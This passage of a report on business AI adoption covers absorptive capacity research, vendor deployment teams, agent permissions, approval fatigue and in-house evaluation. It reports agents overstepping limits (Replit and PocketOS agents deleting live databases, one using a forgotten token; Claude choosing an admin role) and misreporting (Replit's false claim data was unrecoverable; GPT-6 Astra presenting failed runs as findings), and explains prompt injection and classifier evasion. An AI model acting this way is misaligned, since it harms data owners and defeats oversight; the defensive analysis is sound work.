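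A second method, which tries to separate the effect of AI from the reasons for adopting it, gave a productivity loss of about 44 per cent. McElheran and colleagues apply that figure only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had staff with AI skills, and do not think it represents digitally advanced firms. It is hard to believe that many plants lost nearly half their productivity to AI and carried on, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

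Early adopters that survived the dip later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, an AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2 per cent more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. McElheran and colleagues found that the dip involved real disruption, whereas the original theory treats it largely as a measurement problem. Plants that used AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers.

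Older plants had the largest productivity losses. About half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had previously worked, such as "lean" manufacturing, which relies on small stocks and quick responses to problems. This complicates a simple reading of Cohen and Levinthal, in which existing knowledge helps a firm absorb more. An old factory presumably has more knowledge about making its product than a new one does, but much of that knowledge is in its routines, and a firm can lose it by changing the routines to suit the technology. An insurer runs the same risk if it scraps a claims process to make room for an AI agent.

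The comparison is limited because McElheran and colleagues could not see exactly when each plant adopted AI or when its gains overtook its losses, and their performance data end in 2022. They also studied AI in the production of physical goods. An insurer that rents a model needs no robots and keeps no half-finished goods, so its initial dip in performance may be shallower and shorter.

The J-curve also gives no reason to expect gains at firms that have not made the investment, such as the majority of firms using AI in North Carolina, which had made no operational changes. If their productivity has not risen, that may be because they bought a tool and changed nothing else, rather than because they are at the bottom of a J-curve.

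### Firms that start with some of the investment made

Some companies may have already done part of the work of fitting in a model when they adopted an earlier technology. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) tests this with remote work. Companies that let people work from home during the pandemic had to make much the same changes that an AI agent requires: they had to put documents into shared systems, secure access from outside and arrange work so that colleagues could hand it over without meeting.

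Schubert used a database of nearly all online job adverts in the United States and counted how many mentioned generative AI in the year to September 2024. Managers who like new technology may favour both remote work and AI, which would make a direct comparison of remote and office-based firms misleading, so Schubert looked for outside pressure on firms to offer remote work. This pressure is strongest when a firm's jobs can be done from home and it recruits in cities where many other employers' jobs can be too. Schubert isolated the combined effect of these two conditions as they stood in 2019, adjusting for each condition separately and for industry, earlier hiring for technical skills and how useful generative AI would be in the firm's occupations.

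A remote share that was 10 percentage points higher in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of adverts mentioning generative AI by about 0.4 percentage points. In a comparison of occupations within the same firm, the increase was about 0.7 points. These effects are large, since the average firm mentioned generative AI in only about 0.1 per cent of its adverts.

The result most relevant to absorptive capacity is that, among firms where generative AI could make a similar share of the work more productive, those that had hired for technical and managerial skills adopted more of it. Remote work pushed firms towards hiring people with those skills. The effect of remote work on AI adoption was larger at firms that had ordered staff back to the office. Schubert takes such an order as a sign that remote work had gone badly there, and suggests that these firms turned to AI to avoid its drawbacks. If so,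 both good and bad experiences with remote work led firms to adopt AI.

Job adverts show what a firm wants from recruits, but not whether it has an AI system in production or how its current staff use one. The estimated effects were much larger than those from a plain comparison. Schubert concludes from this that firms which choose remote work are otherwise less inclined to adopt generative AI. Another possibility is that firms under pressure to offer remote work differ in some way the adjustments missed. The adverts stop in September 2024, when few businesses had agents, so the study is better evidence about early interest in generative AI than about the steps an insurer has to take now.

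### Teaching firms where to look

An experiment can test more directly whether outside help raises capacity. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports one with 515 high-growth startups. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every firm in the ten-week programme received API credits, access to frontier models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how companies built around AI organise their work, teams and business models. The others attended general entrepreneurship workshops.

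The firms that saw the case studies found 44 per cent more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue of the other group. They also sought 39.5 per cent less outside capital, but their demand for labour did not change.

Both groups had the same models and technical training, so neither the models nor the training can explain the difference. The case studies added knowledge of where AI might be useful. Kim and colleagues call finding these uses the mapping problem, and it corresponds to recognition, the first of the three abilities in Cohen and Levinthal's definition. Ten weeks were apparently enough to improve recognition, at least in firms that were still deciding how to work.

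The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a few very successful firms account for much of the average. The firms' revenues may also have been small to begin with. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard highlights one startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme. Doubling revenue of that size is much easier than doubling an insurer's.

The blog post *The Mapping Problem*, by thinkingaides, questions whether the finding applies to law firms and large established companies without some adaptation. It also objects that the case studies praised new ways of organising work without warning which of them were fragile, meaning that one failed step can ruin the whole chain. That objection matters more as a firm grows. A startup with four customers can phone them to apologise, but an insurer might send out thousands of wrong refusals before anyone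 notices. The published headline results concern growth and cover little about errors.

Even with those doubts, the experiment suggests that an established company like the insurer could cheaply try showing its claims managers, in detail, how other companies have reorganised similar work. Training staff to use the tools is also worthwhile, and Yalcinkaya and Bidwell list high-quality training among the best ways to increase use. But the startups in the control group had technical training and still found fewer uses.

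### Engineers from the model developers

The companies that build frontier models now sell help with all of these steps. In May 2026, OpenAI announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it majority-owns and controls, with 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators as partners (OpenAI, 2026). The company had more than $4 billion of initial investment and planned to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. By July it had agreed to buy a second firm, which would bring its number of engineers into the hundreds (Axios, *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, 2026).

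These "forward deployed engineers" work inside the customer's organisation. OpenAI says a typical engagement starts with a study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers and the engineers then choose a few workflows, and the engineers design, build, test and deploy systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. According to Zhao, a team usually has one to five engineers and stays for months or years.

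Anthropic set up a similar business in the same month with Goldman Sachs and the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes the new business's customers as mid-sized companies, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build and run frontier deployments themselves. In a group of medical practices, for instance, engineers would meet clinicians and IT staff to find out what takes up their time, then build tools for documentation and billing codes based on what they learn.

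The business launched in July as Ode, a $1.5 billion venture that sends small teams of senior engineers to its customers. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*, reports that Ode uses Anthropic's models where it can and rivals' models otherwise. In October, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*, reported plans for another consultancy, with offices in London and Berlin. Goldman Sachs, which had Anthropic engineers working in its technology teams, is a founding partner of both Ode and OpenAI's company.

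Other technology companies have also invested in deployment. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft committed $2.5 billion and roughly 6,000 engineers, consultants and industry specialists to a unit of this kind, and Amazon $1 billion to another. Developers would be unlikely to spend so much on deployment if customers could easily manage alone. They also have a commercial reason to do so, since a customer that gets a system into production will keep paying for the model.

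Engineers are scarce compared with the number of potential customers. If OpenAI's company had 500 engineers in teams of one to five, it could serve between 100 and 500 customers at a time. The company's investment and consulting partners alone sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and OpenAI says more than a million businesses have adopted its products. In November 2026 the owners of such ventures were still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers, according to The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. Most organisations will have to find this kind of help elsewhere or do without it.

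### Building capacity or replacing it

Embedded engineers add to a customer's absorptive capacity if its own staff can do more after they leave. BBVA's experience is encouraging. Zhao reports that its head of risk transformation, Fran Martínez López, recalled the engineers explaining how to build this kind of system. The team had already spent months on the problem, and Cohen and Levinthal would expect that prior knowledge to help it retain what the engineers taught.

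The engineers' employers have priorities other than teaching the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer* advert, for a post in London, lists three measures of success: use in production, measurable effects on the customer's workflows, and feedback that changes OpenAI's own products and models. None of them covers what the customer's staff have learned. The newsletter Engineering Leadership reports that OpenAI wants its separate internal team of these engineers to stay fairly small and gather insights for product development and research.

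Some of the learning therefore goes to the vendor. OpenAI says it expects its deployment company to identify the solutions that work best and take them to more organisations. This should speed up diffusion, and an insurer may gain from what the vendor's engineers learned at a bank. But a method that the insurer's own claims handlers worked out over years may also become part of a service available to its competitors.

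For the mid-sized companies that Ode serves, the plan is closer to replacing in-house expertise with a vendor's. Anthropic says these companies lack the resources to build or run such systems, and promises long-term support. Relying on an outside firm isn't wrong in itself, and many companies do so for payroll. But a company can check its payroll fairly easily, whereas one without its own expertise must take the vendor's word that an agent is judging claims well. PYMNTS adds that systems built with one vendor's tools deepen dependence on that vendor over time, even when the contract allows others.

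A practical test would be to ask the insurer's own staff, a month after the engineers leave, to change a rule, add some difficult claims to the test set and work out why the agent fails on them. The deployment businesses do not seem to have published such results, and they are too new to have many former customers. How vendors charge could also matter, because an engineer paid by results has good reason to make the system work but less reason to spend a week teaching somebody else to maintain it.

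### Agents that do their own integration

If engineers are scarce, agents might do part of their work, because much of integration is writing software, which agents can do. One startup in the experiment by Kim and colleagues built a complete AI pipeline for classification, compliance checks and bid pricing without hiring technical staff. Another rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff as a chain of AI modules. At BBVA, agents took over some of the work of checking other agents. These cases come from enthusiastic accounts, and the two startups had few old systems to connect.

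Established organisations present agents with harder material. Practitioners in the interview study AiNews describes reported poor results with proprietary programming languages and internal protocols, which are rare in training data. They also had trouble supplying a model with knowledge from many sources at once, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Some companies would not expose confidential data to the systems. Better models will probably take in more text at once and handle unfamiliar code better if they are given its documentation, but they cannot help with that code if the company has lost the documentation and its last expert has retired.

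Demirer similarly told MIT Sloan that AI tools can clear a bottleneck as long as technical or institutional knowledge does not define the process. This suggests that agents will make connecting data and building the harness much cheaper, but will help less with choosing tasks, redesigning jobs and assigning responsibility. Integration costs would then fall most for companies whose rules are already clear, while companies with dozens of variants of the same process would reach that harder work sooner.

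Agents can at least make that part easier to see. At the insurer, an agent could work out how the old policy database stores its records, write the code that connects it to the claims system and compare 10,000 past decisions with the manual. It might find that the Leeds office waives the excess twice as often as the Bristol office. A claims manager would then have to talk to both offices to decide which is right before giving the agent a rule. Leeds may be careless, or its handlers may have learned something about keeping customers that nobody in Bristol knows.

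## Granting permissions to AI agents

Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to pay its suppliers. About 10,000 invoices a year arrive by email, and for each one somebody has to find the purchase order, confirm that the goods arrived, record the invoice in the accounts system and instruct the bank to pay. Once engineers connect a frontier model to these systems, it can probably do every step, but the company still has to decide which steps to allow. An agent with too few permissions can do little more than search for records, which makes it poor value, but one with too many can pay a forged invoice before anybody checks it.

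### How an agent gets access

Access control has three parts. Identification establishes which person or program is making a request, authentication proves it, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. The manufacturer could register the agent under its own name and issue it a credential, such as a secret key. The agent sends the credential to an identity service and gets back an access token, a short piece of data that specifies what the holder may do and when the token expires. It attaches the token to each request, and the accounts system checks the token before releasing a record. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists OAuth 2.0, an established standard for such tokens, among the standards that could work for agents. The paper is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and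 Technology (NIST), the US government body that writes much of the guidance on computer security.

People commonly lend an agent their own login, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026. A clerk in a manufacturer's accounts department may be able to pay invoices, change suppliers' bank details and read the payroll. An agent with the clerk's login can do all of that, although it needs only some of that access. The log attributes every payment to the clerk, so an auditor can't tell which ones the agent made. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's account causes the same problem.

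NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The manufacturer could then let its agent read purchase orders and create payments but keep it out of the payroll. This follows the rule of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. The manufacturer could also cut off the agent without locking out the clerk. However, somebody has to keep a register of agents and remove those no longer in use.

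An agent with its own identity can still be dangerous if it has more rights than the people who give it instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy". An ordinary employee could exploit one by asking it to do something the employee isn't allowed to do.

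Delegation reduces the risk that someone will use an agent to do something they lack permission to do themselves. The agent's access token identifies both the agent and the person it is acting for, so the system can refuse anything that either of them lacks permission to do. If a warehouse worker asks the invoice agent for the finance director's expenses, the request fails, even though the agent can read them when the finance director asks.

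Credentials also need to expire. Static API keys are the quickest way to get a trial running, but NIST warns against them. Anyone who obtains one can use it, it often gives access to everything a service offers, and people leave copies in configuration files and logs. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens in September.

### Why existing access systems fit agents badly

An ordinary payment program follows the same steps every time, so an administrator can list the permissions it needs. An employee's work is less predictable, but employees act slowly, usually know what the company would object to, and can lose their jobs. An agent's work can be as varied as an employee's, but the agent acts as fast as a program.

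Nobody can list in advance all the steps an agent might take. If an invoice has no order number, for example, the agent might search old emails, open a contract or look at the warehouse's records. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and NIST has not yet published a worked answer. Administrators tend to grant broad access so that the agent doesn't get stuck. NIST warns that an agent with broad access may use data or tools that nobody expected, and that even a restricted agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

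Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. Updating a supplier's bank details and paying an approved invoice are routine tasks, but an agent that can do both can send money to any account. Companies have long given these jobs to different people for that reason. An agent that can read contracts and send email can send one supplier's confidential prices to another. An administrator who reviews 20 permissions one at a time makes 20 decisions, but those permissions form 190 pairs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend dividing the work among agents with separate roles, so that one agent reads documents and another takes actions.

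The least familiar problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the operator priority, but nothing in the software strictly separates the operator's instructions from the documents. For example, an invoice could include a line in white text on a white background stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent must update the account before paying. A clerk would not see the line, but the agent would read it with the rest of the invoice.

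Models have become much better at resisting such attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with auto mode, an automated check on each action. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 per cent succeeded with a comparable check and 19.03 per cent when the model had full access. All four models now have successors, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result.

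A score of zero also does not rule out successful attacks. Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks. Even no successes in 72 independent scenarios would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent (3 ÷ 72, a standard approximation). An attacker who fails can rewrite the invoice and send it again. The manufacturer should therefore assume that an injection will sometimes work and limit what it can do. If the agent can pay only into accounts already on file and cannot edit them, the white line cannot send money to a new account.

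### A ladder of autonomy

Companies can choose how much to trust an agent, from not using it at all to trusting it fully. The table lists five levels of autonomy for the invoice agent, from least to most.

| Level | What the agent does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Finds the order and the delivery record | Decide and pay |
| Propose | Drafts a payment it has no permission to send | Check the draft and enter the payment themselves |
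| Act with approval | Prepares a payment and sends it once somebody agrees | Approve or refuse each payment |
| Act within limits | Pays known suppliers up to a set amount | Handle the rest and check samples |
| Act freely | Pays any invoice it judges to be valid | Look at the results afterwards |

Proposing a payment and making one with approval may look alike to the clerk, but errors are easier to miss with approval. The clerk has to enter a proposed payment, and so reads the amount and account number at least once, but can approve one by clicking a button without reading either.

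One agent can be at several levels at once. The manufacturer might let it pay small invoices from known suppliers, require approval for large ones and allow it only to propose changes to bank details. The joint guidance recommends widening an agent's access in stages and reducing it after failures. Setting permissions this way takes some absorptive capacity, because the company has to know its payments well enough to say which are routine. A company that doesn't know will probably grant either almost nothing or almost everything.

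The software that carries out an agent's actions should enforce the limits on them. For example, an accounts system can reject any payment over $1,000 made under the agent's identity, even if the model makes a mistake. If the limit is only in the agent's instructions, a misunderstanding or a prompt injection can lead the agent to exceed it. For the same reason, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies never to let an agent change its own permissions or decide when it needs a person's approval.

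### What a wrong action costs

A simple calculation helps to choose a level:

expected loss = number of actions × share that are wrong × share of those not caught × cost of each

Suppose the agent pays all 10,000 invoices and gets one in 1,000 wrong, which makes ten wrong payments a year. If the company's existing checks miss 20 per cent of these, two go undetected, and at $5,000 each the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The company can estimate the agent's error rate by testing it on the company's own past invoices. It should also compare the expected loss with what its clerks lose now. If they lose $15,000 a year through similar mistakes, the agent is an improvement.

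A spending limit can change the result a great deal, because a few large invoices usually account for most of the money. Suppose that 9,000 of the invoices are for less than $1,000 and average $300, while the other 1,000 average $47,300, so the overall average is still $5,000. Suppose also that a wrong payment costs the full amount of the invoice. If the agent can pay only the small invoices without approval, its expected loss on them is 9,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 × $300 = $540. It still handles 90 per cent of the invoices, but about 95 per cent of the original expected loss has moved to the large ones, which now need a person's approval. How much of that loss the company avoids depends on how carefully that person checks them.

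Reversibility reduces the cost of each mistake. If the manufacturer could recover three quarters of the money from wrong payments, the cost of each would fall from $5,000 to $1,250 and the expected loss on all 10,000 invoices would fall to $2,500. Holding each payment for a day before the bank sends it gives the existing checks more time to catch mistakes, so fewer wrong payments go out. Suppliers rarely mind waiting one more day, so this may be the cheapest protection available. Emails to customers have no equivalent protection because nobody can take them back.

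The formula gives an average, and the worst year can be far worse. An agent that misreads one supplier's new invoice format will misread it every time, so its mistakes come in batches. Attacks don't come at a steady rate either, and attackers will try for the largest payment the system allows. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total the agent can pay each day. Its small invoices come to about $10,800 per working day, so a limit of $20,000 would rarely get in the way. If the company notices a fraud within three days, it could lose at most $60,000.

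### How much autonomy people grant

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

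That seems plausible for code, where a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. It would work badly for payments, because someone who interrupts the invoice agent a minute after a transfer is too late to stop it. More cautious users may also have given up on the agent before they reached 750 sessions, in which case the figures partly reflect who stayed.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, while the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

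Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. It estimated that 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73 per cent had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent of those on the most complex, where checking each step is least practical.

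These estimates are rough because Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see later checks in customers' own systems or tell whether some actions were simulations. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the sample contains little about agents that pay suppliers or settle insurance claims.

### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve each action is a weaker safeguard when there are many requests, because people stop reading them. Claude Code used to require approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and argues that many of the approvals were not meaningful reviews. By August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97 per cent. A high approval rate is by itself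 weak evidence of careless review, since most requests are harmless and users should approve them.

In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, which uses a separate AI classifier to judge each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

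The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic also ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default. The drop during the session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Auto mode still let through 116 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

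The company also reports results from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work.

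Many users were already avoiding permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active users had set rules that automatically approved some commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. An organisation that requires approval for every action may therefore have less control than one that rarely requires it.

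An organisation can reduce the number of approvals an agent needs by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run commands but cannot reach anything outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Sandboxing also does little for an agent whose job is to act on outside systems, such as one that pays invoices.

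Automated checks such as auto mode do not become less reliable with repetition, but they can make mistakes, and attackers can study them. In a two-week trial, the safety organisation Apollo Research wrote attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. The improved version also caught more of the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, but it missed about 2 per cent of attacks that the earlier version had caught.

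Another approach is to ask people to approve fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval but only 3 per cent of its requests to take individual actions. Some of the plans were presumably rejected over taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that people had read them. NIST compares approval fatigue to the way attackers send login requests until the victim accepts one, and mentions approved "flight plans" as a possible remedy.

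If a clerk at the manufacturer had to approve all 10,000 payments, they would review about 40 each working day, nearly all of them correct. With the $1,000 limit, they would review only about four, which leaves time to compare each one with its order. If the clerk still approved requests with little checking and caught only 13.6 per cent of the mistakes that the other checks miss, the expected loss on large invoices would be about $8,200, and the limit would have achieved very little.

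### When agents have destroyed data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. The agent had permission to write to the live database, and the ban on changes was only an instruction in the conversation. It also wrongly told Lemkin that the data was unrecoverable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

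The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon cloud service had gone down for 13 hours the previous December, after the company's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed the cause, blaming user error rather than AI because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It said the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The two accounts are compatible. An engineer with the same permissions might never have chosen to delete the environment, but the agent could delete it only because those permissions were too broad.

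According to Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, a coding agent running on a Claude model deleted the company's live database and its backups in April 2026. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a forgotten access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the data at the hosting company Railway. The token was created to manage domain names, but it allowed any operation on the account. Railway recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately.

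None of these cases involved an attacker. In each, the agent had access that its task didn't require, and most of the remedies would also protect against a careless employee. The cases became known because an affected customer complained or a newspaper investigated, so they don't show how often agents cause such damage.

Anthropic has described three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another session, it tried to shut down processes in bulk and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, a user asked it to set up read-only billing access, and it chose a role with full administrative control. All three were shortcuts towards a legitimate goal. The third also shows the risk of using agents to manage permissions,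 since Claude would have created the excessive access itself.

### What governments advise

The fullest official advice is the joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, which CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced on 1 May. It contains more than a hundred recommended practices. Some, such as cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code, are beyond most firms unless a vendor builds them in. An ordinary firm can manage the central ones:

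- Keep a register of agents, with a separate identity for each and a named person who answers for it.
- Give each agent the least access its task needs, through credentials that expire.
- Require a person's approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.
- Keep logs that the agent cannot alter.
- Plan how to stop the agent and restore an earlier state.

The agencies also suggest asking whether the task is necessary. A firm that pays one supplier 300 small invoices a year could ask for a single monthly bill instead, which carries less risk than having an agent pay the invoices.

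NIST's work on identity is less advanced. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, Galluzzo still described the project to demonstrate working solutions as only planned. NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October, and it has proposed versions of its standard security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. A firm that deploys an agent now can use established standards for tokens and identities, but there is no finished official guidance on how to combine them.

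*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices covering incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or controls. "Super intelligence" again means AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. One practice is to verify and strengthen the agent's containment before letting it resume work. Under this practice, PocketOS would have needed to search its files for other forgotten tokens before restarting its coding agent.

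The joint guidance is strictest about which tasks to give agents, advising organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. New Business includes similar British advice to start small and plan for failure. Taken literally, the joint guidance would rule out using agents to pay invoices, and certainly Goldman Sachs's plans to use them for trade accounting. But it also describes controls for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody gave agents such work. Risk depends on an agent's permissions as well as its task. Paying $300 to a supplier already on file, with a day's delay and a daily limit, is fairly low-risk unless the agent can also change where the money goes.

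## Testing a system on the organisation's own tasks

The calculations for the manufacturer's invoice agent used an assumed error rate of one invoice in 1,000. The company can't look up the actual rate. AI developers and research groups publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method, but no public benchmark includes this company's suppliers, purchase orders or accounts system. To measure the rate, the company needs an in-house evaluation, which tests the agent on the company's own tasks by its own standard of acceptable work.

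### What a benchmark score leaves open

A benchmark may not test the work a company wants a model to do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the index, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company choosing a coding model by the overall score would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

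Benchmarks leave out some kinds of work altogether. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including finance, law and chip design. They deliberately left out government and real estate because they wanted to follow the fields where frontier models will matter most, so an estate agent would learn little from the benchmark.

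Designers also prefer tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks are limited to "clean" tasks with definite answers because tests must be run quickly and often, while real work is messier. Its example is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after the benchmark came out, yet AI's effect on the economy remained small. This example supports the argument less than it seems to, because if organisations were slow to integrate AI, the same pattern would appear even with a perfect benchmark.

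The standard of success matters as much as the choice of tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, and counts a project as automated only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5, a later model than the one that matched experts on GDPval, met this standard on 6.3 per cent of projects. Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both, but the contrast with GDPval shows how much a score can depend on the tasks and the standard.

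The harness can also affect the result. The Center for AI Safety gave newer models a stronger harness than earlier ones, so better models may not account for all of the rise from 2.5 per cent, the best result when the index began. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with rival models on computer tasks designed to elicit misbehaviour, it used a generic harness without the automatic review and confirmation rules that its own products normally add. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but customers will run a model in a different harness with different protections.

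Finally, benchmarks usually count all wrong answers equally. If the invoice agent misspells a supplier's name in a note, the manufacturer loses nothing, but a payment to the wrong account may cost it $5,000. Scores also leave out time and money. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 topped the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. A law firm might pay that for an overnight search of case files, but few companies would pay it to process a $300 invoice, though an invoice would take the model much less work.

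### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has published an unusually detailed example of an organisation testing models on its own tasks. The testing began in February 2026, when one of its researchers gave AI tools three jobs from the working week: rebuilding an interactive website, writing an article and transferring a finished article to two publishing systems. None of the results was good enough to use.

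In October Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

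Epoch AI graded the models' work against rubrics listing what it would expect from an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65 per cent of the rubric items. They consider this a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work. The items a model meets may also be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising lines of research but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

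Some faults would be hard to notice without knowing the subject. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1's faults were easier to see. It produced a chart too crowded to read, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to work from.

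Epoch AI published another round in November, after both companies had released new models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

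If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's newer model gained 17 points on this work and OpenAI's gained none. That should worry anyone who chooses models by their index scores, but the result comes from only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. Two tasks that one model completed perfectly and the other failed completely would alone create a gap of 18 points. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in the same month on GDPx, the benchmark that Kan and colleagues describe, although it did poorly there on software engineering.

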